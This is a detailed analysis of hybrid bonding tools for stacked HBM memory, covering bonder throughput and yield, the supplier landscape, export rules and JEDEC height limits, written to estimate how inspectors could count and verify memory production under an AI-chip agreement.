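Tom's Hardware does not specify whether 1,600 dies an hour is the rate for each bonder or for a whole Kinex system. The calculation assumes it is for each bonder, because it is close to the Chameo's own rating. If it were the rate for a system with six bonders, each bonder would place fewer than 270 dies an hour and make about 35,000 good stacks a year.

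The yield of 60 percent is also an assumption, close to what Samsung reportedly achieved with microbumps early in its HBM4 production. A plant still learning the process, or working in secret without the equipment maker's help, might do far worse. At a yield of 10 percent, the two results fall to about 61,000 and 35,000 stacks. At 95 percent, which is within the range SK hynix wants before it adopts hybrid bonding, the faster case rises to about 580,000.

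The manufacturer could raise output above these figures in two ways. It could stop adding dies to a stack as soon as the infrared check finds a bad joint, which would save the remaining placements, or it could use hybrid bonding for only some layers. Blickman told analysts that some memory makers' roadmaps combine hybrid bonds and solder in one stack. If half the joints in a 20-high stack used solder, the same hybrid bonder could serve twice as many stacks. An inspector should therefore divide a bonder's placements by the number of hybrid-bonded layers, which may be smaller than the number of dies.

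### Why bonders run below their rated speed

Besi labels its figure of 2,000 an hour "dry cycle" but does not define the term. In machine building, it usually means that a machine goes through its motions without doing the real work. A bonder handling finished dies also has to wait for the cameras to establish a good alignment and for the bond to spread without trapping air.

Placing dies faster also makes it harder to place them accurately, which Pleschke and Dragoi say is true of all direct die-to-wafer placement. Around the time of AMD's first hybrid-bonded processors, SemiAnalysis wrote that Besi's claimed 2,000 dies an hour dropped below 1,000 when the machine had to place them to within even 1 µm. Today's machines are better, but they have to place dies to within 0.1 µm. The expert interviewed by In Practise considered 1,000 to 2,000 placements an hour necessary for the method to pay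 off, and said that working so fast causes many misalignments and makes warped dies harder to control.

Zhang, Wong and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) give the most useful recent estimate in *ASML Is Building a Hybrid Bonding Tool!* Their inquiries suggest that die-to-wafer bonders in current applications finish at most one wafer an hour. They do not convert this into placements per hour, which depend on the product. If a wafer has room for 500 dies and the bonder adds one layer, one wafer an hour means 500 placements per hour, a quarter of the rated speed. A logic wafer with smaller dies, or with several placements at each position, would bring the figure closer to the rating. The estimate comes from logic chips because no one yet makes HBM this way in volume.

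People close to the industry agree that hybrid bonders are still slow. Raaijmakers called Kinex's throughput "still poor" in December 2025. In July 2026, in *Besi's blue ocean is slowly turning redder*, he wrote that chipmakers need many bonders because the machines are not yet very productive. Blickman acknowledged that the time it takes to place a die accurately remains an issue, and compared the work ahead to the 25 years Besi has spent making its solder-based machines faster and more accurate.

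The machines will probably improve. Quartr's *BE Semiconductor Industries (BESI) Investor presentation summary* lists a target of more than 5,000 units an hour at 25 nm accuracy. A bonder that reached 5,000 units an hour in production could make about 920,000 good stacks a year at 70 percent use and 60 percent yield. Inspectors would have to revise their estimate for each new model and after upgrades to machines they had already counted.

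### Samsung's planned line

Samsung is reportedly preparing a production line with about 50 die-to-wafer bonders at its campus in Pyeongtaek, South Korea. TrendForce, citing The Elec, reported in July 2026 that installation would begin toward the end of the year and that Samsung expected large-scale production around 2030. *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line* (Wang, 2026) gives the same number but relies on the same article, so the number has only one source. Samsung had not finalized the order at that time. It preferred Besi but was still negotiating changes to the machine, and price was one reason for the delay.

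The table shows how many good 20-high stacks one bonder and a line of 50 would make per year, according to the formula. The last row uses the 500 placements an hour derived from the estimate by Zhang and colleagues.

| Placements an hour and time in use | One bonder, 60% good | One bonder, 10% good | 50 bonders, 60% good | 50 bonders, 10% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 an hour, 70% | 370,000 | 61,000 | 18 million | 3.1 million |
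| 1,600 an hour, 50% | 210,000 | 35,000 | 11 million | 1.8 million |
| 500 an hour, 50% | 66,000 | 11,000 | 3.3 million | 550,000 |

The highest and lowest figures for the line differ by a factor of more than 30. An inspector who knew only that the line had 50 bonders could say that it could make millions of stacks in a good year, but could not tell whether a million were missing. Much of the uncertainty would disappear if the plant shared its actual placement rate and operating hours. Samsung also plans to use the line for both memory and logic, so some of the capacity would not go to HBM.

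An order for 50 bonders is large by current standards. One of the biggest users of the technology, a logic customer, has 30 Besi bonders on integrated lines. But Blickman's rule of thumb is that memory needs about four times as many machines as logic, which would mean 520 to 600 bonders on top of the 130 to 150 he counted for logic in early 2026. He added that "it doesn't work exactly like that", and he has an obvious interest in a high estimate. Samsung's line would account for less than a tenth of that memory total.

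At the reported price, 50 Besi bonders would cost around $215 million. Tom's Hardware reports that Micron is spending $7 billion on an HBM packaging plant in Singapore, so the bonders would be a small part of the cost of such a plant.

### Thermocompression bonders for the same stacks

There is no good public figure for how fast thermocompression bonders work on current HBM lines. SemiAnalysis estimated 500 to 1,000 dies an hour for an advanced machine, in an article mostly about Intel's processors. The upper end matches the maximum speed of Besi's Datacon 8800 TC advanced, a thermocompression bonder with two bond heads. Its placement accuracy is 2 µm, twenty times coarser than the hybrid bonder's.

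At those rates, a manufacturer would need 100 to 200 thermocompression bonders to match 50 hybrid bonders running at 2,000 placements an hour. If the hybrid bonders ran at only 500 placements an hour, 25 to 50 thermocompression bonders would be enough. This comparison assumes that both kinds of machine run for the same share of the year and produce the same share of good stacks. Solder is the more mature method, so its yield should be higher at first, and the manufacturer would need somewhat fewer thermocompression bonders than calculated here.

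So a switch to hybrid bonding might not reduce the number of machines that inspectors have to count, at least in its first years, but each machine would cost more. In December 2025, TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025) relayed a price of about 4 billion won for each of seven two-headed thermocompression bonders, two thirds of the price reported for Besi's hybrid machine. SemiAnalysis' older estimate for a thermocompression bonder was $1.25 million.

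### What one missed bonder could make

Inspectors could visit every machine in a fleet of 50, and probably in a fleet of 600 if most were in a few large plants. But their count would have to be nearly perfect. At eight stacks per accelerator and a yield of 60 percent, a single missed bonder could produce enough stacks for about 26,000 to 46,000 accelerators a year. Even at a yield of 10 percent, it could produce enough for roughly 4,000 to 8,000, several times the thousand H100s that could reach the draft agreement's training limit in about twelve days.

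But a hidden bonder would need a large supply of memory dies. At 2,000 placements an hour and 70 percent use, it would consume about 12 million tested dies a year. If each wafer held 500 dies and 80 percent of them worked, that would take about 31,000 wafers a year, or 2,600 a month. Even at 1,600 placements an hour and 50 percent use, it would need about 1,500 wafers a month. A violator would have to divert the wafers from a declared memory factory or build a secret one, which would be much harder to hide than the bonder. So an undeclared machine is most plausible in or near a plant that already makes memory, where its supply of dies would attract less attention.

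A manufacturer could also hide some of the output of bonders that inspectors had already counted by understating its yield, the share of stacks that work. Yield affects output as much as the number of machines does, and an outsider can't tell what it is by looking at the machines. If a plant reported a yield of 10 percent when the true figure was 60 percent, each bonder running at the faster rate would produce about 310,000 undeclared good stacks a year. To catch this, inspectors would need to see test results for the finished stacks or check that the plant had scrapped the ones it reported as failures.

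## Who makes hybrid bonders, and how concentrated the supply is

Inspectors who wanted to find every hybrid bonder would start with the companies that sell them. For die-to-wafer machines, that is mostly Besi, the only supplier whose tools are used in volume production. Supply is currently more concentrated than for HBM thermocompression bonders, which at least three firms sell. This may change before memory makers switch to hybrid bonding, because Besi built its lead in processors and the firms that sell thermocompression bonders to memory makers are also developing hybrid bonders.

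### Besi's order book

By the end of September 2026, 23 customers had ordered more than 215 hybrid bonders from Besi, according to *What Does Besi Do?* (Sean, 2026), a summary of the results Besi published in October. The total was just over 150 at the end of 2025. *Chip company Besi sees order intake rise sharply thanks to strong demand* (Kitson, 2026) reports that hybrid bonders helped push Besi's orders for all products to €342.6 million in the third quarter, almost double the level of a year earlier.

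The figure of 215 includes every order since Besi began selling hybrid bonders, even for machines it has not yet delivered. Besi's chief executive, Richard Blickman, told analysts in July 2026 that a hybrid bonder takes about six months to deliver. Besi took about 65 orders in the first nine months of 2026, or seven a month. At that pace, with a six-month wait, some 40 of the 215 machines would still have been on order in September. The number still on order could be lower, because Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces Q1-26 Results* (2026) describes a significant increase in hybrid bonding orders in the first quarter, and Besi should have delivered most of those machines by the autumn.

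A few sites hold a large share of installed hybrid bonders. Blickman said that AP6, a TSMC advanced packaging plant in Taiwan, has about 60 bonders. If Besi made all of them, the plant accounts for more than a quarter of its orders. Apart from TSMC and one American customer, Besi's buyers were still testing and qualifying the technology in October 2025.

The other machines are harder to track. Besi had about 16 customers in October 2025, and the seven it has added since include a hyperscaler, a company that runs very large data centers. Blickman guessed that the hyperscaler wants to develop smart glasses. The largest assembly subcontractor, which packages chips for other firms, has also taken up hybrid bonding and is qualifying products. An inspector looking for memory production might not think to visit a laboratory that develops smart glasses, even though the same model of bonder can stack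 memory dies.

### What Besi's market share means

The only available estimate of market share comes from Blickman himself. When an analyst asked in October 2025 whether Besi faced more competition in logic, he answered that Besi's share was over 80 percent and that some people put it at 90. He mentioned one unnamed Japanese competitor that had worked alongside Besi for eight years.

A chief executive has an incentive to give a high figure, but independent analysts also see Besi far ahead. Zhang and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that every other supplier of die-to-wafer hybrid bonders was still trying to get its first tool qualified, meaning approved by a customer for production.

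If Besi's share of machines ordered is also 80 to 90 percent, its 215 orders imply that other firms have sold about 25 to 55 machines. Most of these would be trial machines, and some may be too slow or inaccurate for production. But a single unmonitored bonder could make enough stacks for thousands of accelerators a year even at a poor yield, so inspectors would need sales records from the small suppliers as well as from Besi.

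These sales records would show where a machine went but often not what it makes. Blickman said that contract chipmakers are highly secretive and usually refer to products by code names, so even Besi's service engineers cannot tell which product a machine is working on. Inspectors could therefore use the records mainly to find machines, and would have to visit the plant to learn whether a machine makes HBM.

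An outsider also cannot work out from public statements how many hybrid bonders there are and where they are. When an analyst asked in July 2026 how many Besi had shipped and booked that quarter, Blickman replied that the company does not disclose units. An agreement would have to oblige Besi to give inspectors serial numbers, delivery addresses and records of later moves. Service contracts could help inspectors track those moves, since machines this precise need spare parts and calibration.

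### Applied Materials raises its stake

Applied Materials, the American company that builds the Kinex system with Besi, bought 9 percent of Besi in April 2025, after the two had worked together since 2020 (Applied Materials, 2025). On October 26, 2026, it agreed to buy enough shares to raise its stake to about 20 percent.

According to *Applied Materials to lift Besi stake to ~20% via accelerated share purchase* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's US securities filing, Applied will receive the shares only after a US antitrust waiting period ends. It does not intend to own more than 20 percent of Besi or seek a board seat. Besi has also joined Applied's EPIC Center, where the companies will work on hybrid bonding and on placing dies on wafers and panels.

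The purchase doesn't change the number of bonder makers, because Applied does not sell a competing die-to-wafer machine. It could still put Besi's rivals at a disadvantage. Surface preparation affects yield more than the bonder does, and a company that sells only bonders has to persuade customers that its machines will work well with another company's plasma and cleaning tools.

The partnership should give inspectors two sets of records to compare, because both companies contribute equipment to each Kinex system. However, these records would be less independent than those of two unrelated firms, and a customer who buys a stand-alone Chameo leaves a record only at Besi.

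### The Korean challengers and ASMPT

Blickman described the competition for HBM as different from that for logic and "more Korean based". The memory makers SK hynix and Samsung are both Korean, and three Korean equipment makers hope to sell them hybrid bonders.

Hanwha Semitech appears to be the furthest along of the three. *어플라이드, 베시 지분 20%로…AI칩 '하이브리드 본딩' 경쟁 가열* (권, 2026), a Korean survey of the field, reports that Hanwha delivered its first hybrid bonder in 2022 and finished developing a second generation, the SHB2 Nano, in February 2026. The company has been seeking performance tests at customers since the first half of the year. It already supplies SK hynix with thermocompression bonders for HBM.

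Hanmi Semiconductor's chairman argued in 2025 that memory makers did not need hybrid bonders yet, but the company is now building a factory for them in Incheon, which it plans to open in the first half of 2027. It also planned to show a prototype of its second-generation hybrid bonder by the end of 2026. Its main customers are SK hynix and Micron. The factory is a serious commitment, but it is not evidence that the machine works. Wang (2026), in *Hanmi targets advanced packaging market with FC Bonder 3.5*, reported that Hanmi had also launched a tool for packaging AI processors, to reduce its reliance on thermocompression bonders for HBM.

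At a trade fair in July 2026, Samsung's equipment subsidiary SEMES presented its progress on a system that would handle plasma treatment, cleaning, bonding and inspection in one machine, much as Kinex does. The head of its research institute said SEMES was developing the underlying technology with a customer and that he expected memory makers to use hybrid bonding tools in earnest from HBM5 onward.

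ASMPT, an equipment maker based in Singapore, is also on its second generation of hybrid bonder. Its third-quarter results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月之二零二六年第三季度未经审核业绩公布* (2026), describe projects with leading logic and memory customers at the sampling, evaluation and qualification stages. The company considers the machine competitive in accuracy, speed and use of floor space, but it gives no figures and announces no production order for the machine.

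| Maker | Home country | Stage of its die-to-wafer hybrid bonder in late 2026 | Ties to HBM makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besi | Netherlands | Volume production for logic, tests for HBM | Its tools are at all three large HBM makers |
| ASMPT | Singapore | Second generation in sampling, evaluation and qualification | Sells thermocompression bonders to SK hynix |
| Hanwha Semitech | South Korea | Second generation finished, customer tests sought | Sells thermocompression bonders to SK hynix |
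| Hanmi | South Korea | Second-generation prototype due by the end of 2026 | SK hynix and Micron are its main customers |
| SEMES | South Korea | Integrated system in development | Samsung owns it |
| ASML | Netherlands | Unannounced, inferred mainly from patents | None known for bonding |

Samsung owns SEMES, so inspectors could not use SEMES's sales records as an independent check on how many bonders Samsung has. They would need other evidence, such as purchases of the precision stages and cameras that go into each machine. The same concern applies less strongly to any Korean supplier of a Korean memory plant, because one government could pressure both. Besi's records come from another country, so they are more valuable for checking a South Korean plant than Besi's market share alone would suggest.

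### ASML's possible entry

ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, has not announced a hybrid bonder, but Zhang and colleagues infer from its patents that it is building one. It filed 27 families of bonding patents between December 2022 and November 2024, most of them on die-to-wafer bonding. It has probably filed others since, but patent offices had not yet published them at the time of the analysis. The Elec, a Korean trade publication, reported in March 2026 that ASML had begun designing the architecture of a bonder with two of its suppliers, Prodrive Technologies and VDL ETG.

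In Besi's bonder, a moving head picks up each die and carries it to the wafer. ASML's patents describe an unusual design in which each die sits on its own holder and travels along a track past stations that inspect it, clean it, activate its surface with plasma and measure it. At the last station, a chuck lifts the wafer to meet the die. Because the holders move independently, other stations could keep working during a slow step.

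Zhang and colleagues think ASML could do better than its rivals on alignment and particle control, because it has solved similar problems in lithography. It could also sell the bonder together with its scanners. A scanner that prints on a wafer covered in bonded dies normally has to locate every die first, but ASML's bonder could give it their positions.

Companies patent many designs they never build, so a patent is weak evidence that a product is coming and weaker evidence of when. The report about suppliers does make this design more credible. Zhang and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to keep the whole track clean and how to adapt the processing tools to work on dies moving along it. They expect makers of advanced logic to adopt the machine first.

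Blickman said Besi's main Taiwanese customer needed more than three years to get hybrid bonding running for logic. If ASML was still designing the architecture in March 2026 and its customers need as long, volume use before 2030 looks unlikely.

### How thermocompression bonders compare

Hanmi, Hanwha Semitech and ASMPT sell thermocompression bonders to SK hynix, and Hanmi also supplies Micron. Besi is trying to enter this market with its TC Next machine. According to Sean, a leading memory customer ordered both TC Next systems and hybrid bonders in the third quarter of 2026 to develop current and future HBM.

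An inspector who wanted a list of thermocompression bonders would need records from several firms and would have to exclude many machines that aren't used for memory. For example, ASMPT reported record orders in the third quarter for thermocompression bonders that attach chips to substrates. Those orders came mainly from subcontractors that package processors.

Because hybrid bonding is new and difficult, only one firm has so far convinced a large manufacturer that its machine is accurate and clean enough for production. Several others are testing machines with customers and already have engineers inside the memory plants. If two or three of them succeed, the suppliers of hybrid bonders for HBM will be largely the same companies that supply thermocompression bonders now.

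### Makers of wafer-to-wafer bonders

Wafer-to-wafer bonders come from different companies, so Besi's share of the die-to-wafer market doesn't apply to them. The best-known makers are EV Group in Austria and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Their machines have been in volume production for years, and Zhang and colleagues expect DRAM makers to start using them, as makers of image sensors and flash memory already do.

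ASML may also enter this market. Zhang and colleagues cite a patent analysis by Inha University in South Korea, which found that ASML is probably developing a wafer-to-wafer bonder based on TWINSCAN, its main lithography platform. Aligning two whole wafers is closer to what a lithography machine already does than handling thousands of loose dies is.

Wafer-to-wafer bonders matter to inspectors mainly because a manufacturer could use them to join memory dies in pairs for HBM. An inspection system that tracked only die-to-wafer bonders would miss this. If it also tracked wafer-to-wafer bonders, it would cover many plants that make only image sensors or flash memory, and inspectors would have to rule those plants out one by one.

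### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese companies have more experience with hybrid bonding than their position in HBM suggests. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main flash memory maker, has used wafer-to-wafer bonding in volume since 2019. It makes the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then joins the two face to face. Its engineers have years of practice polishing copper pads to the right depth, activating surfaces and finding voids.

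Much of that knowledge would carry over to HBM. But YMTC has not had to handle thin dies one at a time to make flash memory, and that is the hard part of hybrid bonding for HBM. A Chinese memory maker that wanted to use hybrid bonding soon might therefore start with wafer-to-wafer bonding and accept the waste, especially if the government cared more about having the chips than about their price.

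Chinese equipment makers are taking a similar approach. Piotech, known for its deposition equipment, sells a wafer-to-wafer bonder, and Naura, the country's largest chip equipment maker, is also moving into hybrid bonding. In October 2026, Hsiao described the largest Chinese toolmakers as buying their way into the field, which suggests they found it too slow to develop the technology alone. If Zhang and colleagues are right that only Besi had a die-to-wafer bonder in volume production that month, none of the Chinese companies had one.

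It is hard to predict how quickly they will catch up. A Chinese bonder for HBM would not need to match Besi's best machine, since current die-to-wafer bonders are more than accurate enough for HBM4. Chinese memory makers may also accept a slow domestic machine if they fear losing access to foreign ones. But controlling particles and improving yield would still take time. Besi needed more than three years at a customer with TSMC's resources, and a less experienced supplier working with a less experienced memory maker would probably need longer.

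For verification, one successful Chinese supplier would matter more than three Korean ones. American inspectors would be most interested in undeclared production in China, and a Chinese toolmaker's records would come from the country under suspicion. The inspectors would need access to the toolmaker's factory, where they could count finished machines and compare the number with purchases of parts. Chinese inspectors would have the same worry about toolmakers in the United States and allied countries, but they could at least compare records across countries.

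### US export rules and the MATCH Act

AI Frontiers found that the US export controls of December 2024 left out hybrid bonding equipment. This gap was still open in February 2026, but export lists can change at short notice, so it may have closed since.

Besi still does business in China. According to Sean, its revenue there fell by €1.2 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its revenue in the rest of the Asia-Pacific region rose by €37.7 million. These figures cover all of Besi's products, so they do not show whether any Chinese customer has received a hybrid bonder.

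Besi is Dutch, ASMPT is based in Singapore and the other challengers are mostly Korean. So to control these machines, the United States would have to claim authority over foreign machines that contain American parts or technology, or persuade the other governments to adopt matching rules. Applied's stake in Besi would not by itself place Besi under American export law, but the United States could more easily restrict the modules that Applied contributes to Kinex.

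The MATCH Act aims to align those foreign rules with American ones. Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders appear to count as a "key chokepoint" under the House text today, because no Chinese firm makes comparable machines in volume. The status of wafer-to-wafer bonders is less clear, because officials would have to decide how many machines count as high volume and whether Piotech's bonder is comparable to EV Group's.

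Under this definition, die-to-wafer bonders could later drop out of the category. They would no longer qualify as a chokepoint once a Chinese company sold enough good machines, and those sales would also weaken the case for denying China foreign ones. The bill has sponsors in both chambers but is not yet law. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

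Such a law might help inspectors, depending on how governments apply it. If exporters needed a license for each machine, governments would record the buyer, the address and the stated use, which is much of what an inspector wants to know. A complete ban would leave fewer foreign machines in China to track but would also push Chinese memory makers toward domestic bonders, which are the hardest for outsiders to count.

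### Is concentration likely to rise or fall?

Besi's lead could last because manufacturers are slow to trust a new bonder. A single bad joint can ruin a 20-high stack, so a memory maker that has spent years tuning its polishing and cleaning around one machine will hesitate to add another. Blickman told analysts that the supplier whose process becomes the reference early has the largest opportunity when volume production begins. Besi has tools at all three large HBM makers, a partner that supplies the surface preparation, and several years of data from logic chip production, which no competitor can match.

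Memory makers, however, do not need everything that Besi's logic customers pay for. Blickman himself said that the distance between connections is less of an issue in HBM and that heat is the main reason to use hybrid bonding there, so a cheaper, less accurate machine might be good enough. SK hynix already buys thermocompression bonders from three suppliers, and Samsung has a subsidiary that wants to build its own hybrid bonder. Samsung's reported bargaining with Besi over the price of 50 machines also shows that cheaper alternatives give a buyer bargaining power.

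Memory orders would decide the outcome. By Blickman's rule of thumb, memory needs about four times as many hybrid bonders as logic, so four fifths of all the machines would eventually be in memory plants. Suppose Besi keeps 80 percent of logic. Its share of the whole fleet would then be:

- 80 percent if it also wins 80 percent of memory
- 56 percent if it wins half of memory
- 36 percent if it wins a quarter of memory

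The second or third outcome seems more likely than the first. Three Korean firms and ASMPT are working on machines that memory makers could use, and only one or two have to succeed for Besi's share to fall well below 80 percent. Zhang and colleagues expect HBM makers to adopt die-to-wafer hybrid bonding no earlier than 2029, if they adopt it at all. Each year of delay gives Besi's rivals more time to qualify their tools, so a switch in 2027 or 2028 would favor Besi.

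Inspectors could manage with five or six suppliers if all of them cooperated. They would still be collecting sales records from a few companies in a few countries, about as many companies as they would need to cover for thermocompression bonders. A Chinese supplier that refused access would be much harder to deal with, even if it had only 5 percent of the world market, because its machines could make up most of the hybrid bonders in the country being inspected.

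Inspectors would benefit from starting a list of hybrid bonders early. In 2026, they could use Besi's records to locate most of the world's die-to-wafer hybrid bonders. By 2030, they would probably need records from several more companies, and would have to trace machines that customers had already moved, resold or taken apart.

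## Where hybrid bonding is used now and when stacked memory will adopt it

Chipmakers already use hybrid bonding in volume for processors, image sensors and flash memory, but not for HBM. Memory makers once expected to adopt it with HBM4, the generation they are now bringing to market. They stayed with solder, partly because the industry raised the height limit for a stack. As of late 2026, most forecasts put the switch at HBM5, which should arrive around the end of the decade.

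### Processors, sensors and flash memory

TSMC makes more hybrid-bonded logic than any other company, according to Tom's Hardware, through a service called System on Integrated Chips (SoIC). AMD was the first customer to use SoIC in volume, both for processors with 3D V-Cache and for the MI300 AI accelerator. The 3D V-Cache processors, sold for gaming PCs and servers, carry an extra die of cache, the fast memory that holds data a processor is about to need. For the MI300, TSMC bonds compute dies onto dies that handle input and output, then places the bonded block beside stacks of HBM in a CoWoS package. The HBM stacks still have microbumps between their dies.

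Intel began shipping Clearwater Forest, a server processor with hybrid bonds 9 µm apart, in the first half of 2026. Fujitsu's Monaka, another server processor, uses TSMC's SoIC.

These companies adopted hybrid bonding early because it gave them far more connections. Microbumps have usually been about 40 µm apart, so about 625 fit in a square millimeter. Hybrid bonds 9 µm apart allow about 12,000 connections in the same area, and TSMC's current 6 µm spacing allows about 28,000. With that many, a cache die can work almost as if it were part of the processor beneath it.

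| Product | What hybrid bonding joins | Method | AI chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD processors with 3D V-Cache | Cache and processor | Die-to-wafer | No |
| AMD MI300 | Compute dies and input/output dies | Die-to-wafer | Yes |
| Intel Clearwater Forest | Compute and input/output dies, and the base dies under them | Die-to-wafer | No |
| Image sensors | Light-sensitive pixels and their circuits | Wafer-to-wafer | No |
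| Flash memory | Memory cells and control circuits | Wafer-to-wafer | No |
| Co-packaged optics | Electronic and optical dies | Die-to-wafer in TSMC's version | No, but it links AI chips |

Co-packaged optics moves the parts that turn electrical signals into light from the edge of a network switch into the switch chip's package. AI data centers are an obvious market because their accelerators exchange large amounts of data. But the optical parts do no computing, so an agreement that counts AI chips would probably not cover them.

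Flash memory is a growing use of hybrid bonding. *Samsung previews zHBM stacked-on-logic concept, 400-layer bonded NAND at FMS 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that Samsung followed China's YMTC in August 2026 by disclosing a flash chip with more than 400 layers that relies on wafer bonding. Some of this memory will store data in AI data centers, but phones and laptops also use flash.

The MI300 is therefore the only AI chip in the table, and many other accelerators do not use hybrid bonding. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies side by side. Almost every major accelerator needs HBM, so hybrid bonding tools would become much more important to the AI supply chain if memory makers adopted them.

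### Why an HBM stack can't simply grow taller

Hybrid bonding appealed to memory makers mainly as a way to save height. Jaesik Lee, a vice president at SK hynix's American subsidiary, explained why height is limited at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. Before attaching a cold plate to an accelerator, manufacturers grind the tops of the processor and the memory stacks down to bare silicon so that the plate can draw heat from all of them. A standard logic wafer is 775 µm thick, so a taller memory stack would stick up above the processor beside it, according to Tom's Hardware's coverage of the talk.

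JEDEC, the association that sets memory standards, caps the height of each HBM generation. Dividing the cap by the number of memory dies gives the room available for each layer, meaning one die and the gap beneath it:

| Stack | Height limit | Memory dies | Room per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 720 µm | 12 | 60 µm |
| HBM4 | 775 µm | 16 | 48 µm |
| 20-high at the HBM4 limit | 775 µm | 20 | 39 µm |
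| 20-high at 825 µm | 825 µm | 20 | 41 µm |
| 20-high at 900 µm | 900 µm | 20 | 45 µm |
| 20-high at 1,000 µm | 1,000 µm | 20 | 50 µm |

The base die also takes up some of the height, so the real figures are a few micrometers lower. Tom's Hardware reports that the memory dies in SK hynix's 16-high HBM4 are around 50 µm thick, but they must be somewhat thinner, because sixteen dies of exactly 50 µm would already be 800 µm tall. Semiconductor Engineering gives a range of 30 to 50 µm for HBM in general.

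To fit sixteen dies, SK hynix also halved the gap between them compared with its 12-high stack. Lee called this the main manufacturing challenge of 16-high HBM, because the liquid filler has to flow into the narrow gaps while the thin dies tend to bend. Hybrid bonding removes the gap, so a manufacturer could fit more dies under the same height limit or leave each die thicker.

Raising the height limit would achieve much the same thing without new machines. In April 2026, TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* relayed Korean press reports that JEDEC was considering a limit of about 900 µm, starting with HBM4E. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* said that by July the range under discussion for later generations, including 20-high HBM5, was 900 to 1,000 µm. Tom's Hardware gave a lower range of 825 to 900 µm in August.

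The case for hybrid bonding depends heavily on the choice within that range. At 1,000 µm, each layer of a 20-high stack would have slightly more room than a layer of 16-high HBM4, which SK hynix already builds with solder, so much of the pressure to save height would disappear. At 825 µm, each layer would have to be about 7 µm thinner than in HBM4, which would make hybrid bonding far more attractive.

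Any limit above 775 µm brings back the problem Lee described. A 1,000 µm stack would rise 225 µm above the top of the processor, and accelerator designers would have to make up the difference, perhaps with a shaped cold plate or an extra piece of silicon. Memory makers therefore need these customers to agree to a higher limit. The customers are well represented in the discussion. A marketing director at Nvidia chaired JEDEC's HBM subcommittee when JEDEC published the HBM4 standard.

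### When JEDEC adopted the 775 µm limit

Published accounts disagree about when the limit rose from 720 to 775 µm. Tom's Hardware's 2026 survey of hybrid bonding dates the decision to January 2026, but JEDEC's own announcements point to an earlier date. In July 2024, JEDEC described the HBM4 standard as nearing completion (JEDEC, 2024), and in April 2025 it announced that it had published the standard, with support for stacks of up to 16 dies.

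Neither announcement gives a height, but within days of the standard's publication, TrendForce's *JEDEC Finalizes HBM4 Standard, Potentially Easing Pressure on Hybrid Bonding Adoption* (2025) reported that JEDEC had confirmed 775 µm for both 12-high and 16-high HBM4. So April 2025 is the best date for the formal adoption of that height, and January 2026 is too late.

About a year earlier, in early 2024, ZDNet Korea reported that the companies involved had agreed on a thickness of 775 µm in a third round of talks, according to TweakTown's *JEDEC chills on next-gen HBM4 thickness*. Two earlier rounds had failed because some participants opposed the change. A JEDEC proposal for 900 µm or more could likewise pass even if it looks stuck.

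### Customers are asking for shorter stacks

Demand for taller stacks, which put more memory beside each processor, has been weaker than memory makers expected. A memory executive told ZDNet that talks with customers about 16-high HBM remained limited and that 12-high stacks would stay the mainstream form of HBM4E, TrendForce reported in July 2026.

Nvidia has since shown interest in even shorter stacks. Samsung and SK hynix aim to ship 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia in volume from the second quarter of 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026). Nvidia was reassessing the memory for Rubin Ultra, one of its next accelerators. Eight dies under a 775 µm height limit have about 97 µm each, so manufacturers don't need hybrid bonding to meet the limit.

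A memory shortage may explain some of this. SK hynix's chief executive has forecast that 2027 will be the worst year for memory supply, and an 8-high stack uses half as many memory dies as a 16-high one. If so, demand for tall stacks could recover once supply improves, but customers that design their accelerators around shorter stacks may not return to taller ones.

### Other ways to remove heat

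Hybrid bonding also helps a stack shed heat. In a stack with solder, the filler between the dies conducts heat poorly, and hybrid bonding eliminates it. At Nvidia's developer conference in March 2026, Samsung claimed that the method lowered thermal resistance by more than 20 percent compared with thermocompression bonding. The figure comes from a company promoting its own technology, but hybrid bonding clearly does lower thermal resistance.

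HBM needs better cooling. According to SK hynix's figures, the heat burden rises 2.2 times over the generations Lee presented. But TrendForce reports that Samsung and SK hynix are testing ways other than hybrid bonding to cool HBM5. Samsung's Heat Path Block (HPB) and SK hynix's iHBM both add structures beside the memory dies to carry heat out of the stack.

Lee said that SK hynix cannot add its heat blocks to any generation already in design. The blocks will therefore do little for HBM4E. They will compete with hybrid bonding in HBM5, the generation in which most forecasters now expect manufacturers to adopt it. A manufacturer could use both, but if the blocks work well enough alone, it has less reason to accept the risks of a new bonding method.

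### Cost, yield and larger dies

HBM4's microbumps are about 10 µm apart, roughly the limit of current solder methods. A memory maker that switched to hybrid bonding at the same spacing would get a thinner stack and better cooling, but not the large increase in connections that processor makers got. Semiconductor Engineering concludes that switching would not yet make economic sense. As long as one competitor can build an acceptable stack with solder, a manufacturer with a more expensive process has to match that stack's price.

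Difficulties with polishing and heating raise the cost further, as do the losses that add up in a tall stack. Chiang reported in August 2026 that problems with heat and polishing could now delay even the HBM5 date.

Manufacturers can also add memory by making each die larger. A wider die holds more memory cells and leaves room for more connections, so the stack doesn't have to grow taller. Hanmi has designed a thermocompression bonder for such dies, the Wide TC Bonder, which it aims to launch in 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*). According to TrendForce, demand for this bonder is increasing because manufacturers are choosing larger dies over hybrid bonding. However, fewer large dies fit on a wafer, a single defect wastes more silicon, and each stack takes up more of the accelerator's package.

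Patents could raise the price further. Adeia, which owns many bonding patents, sued AMD in 2025 over the hybrid bonding in 3D V-Cache, alleging that it infringed ten of them. The case concerns processors, but a memory maker might also have to pay for a license or design around the patents.

### More connections per stack

The best reason to expect a switch to hybrid bonding is that future stacks will need more connections. Each HBM4 stack exchanges data with the processor over 2,048 lines, twice as many as HBM3. Semiconductor Engineering expects HBM5 to double that to 4,096. Industry observers cited by TrendForce predict that this growth will revive the need for hybrid bonding even if JEDEC relaxes the height limit.

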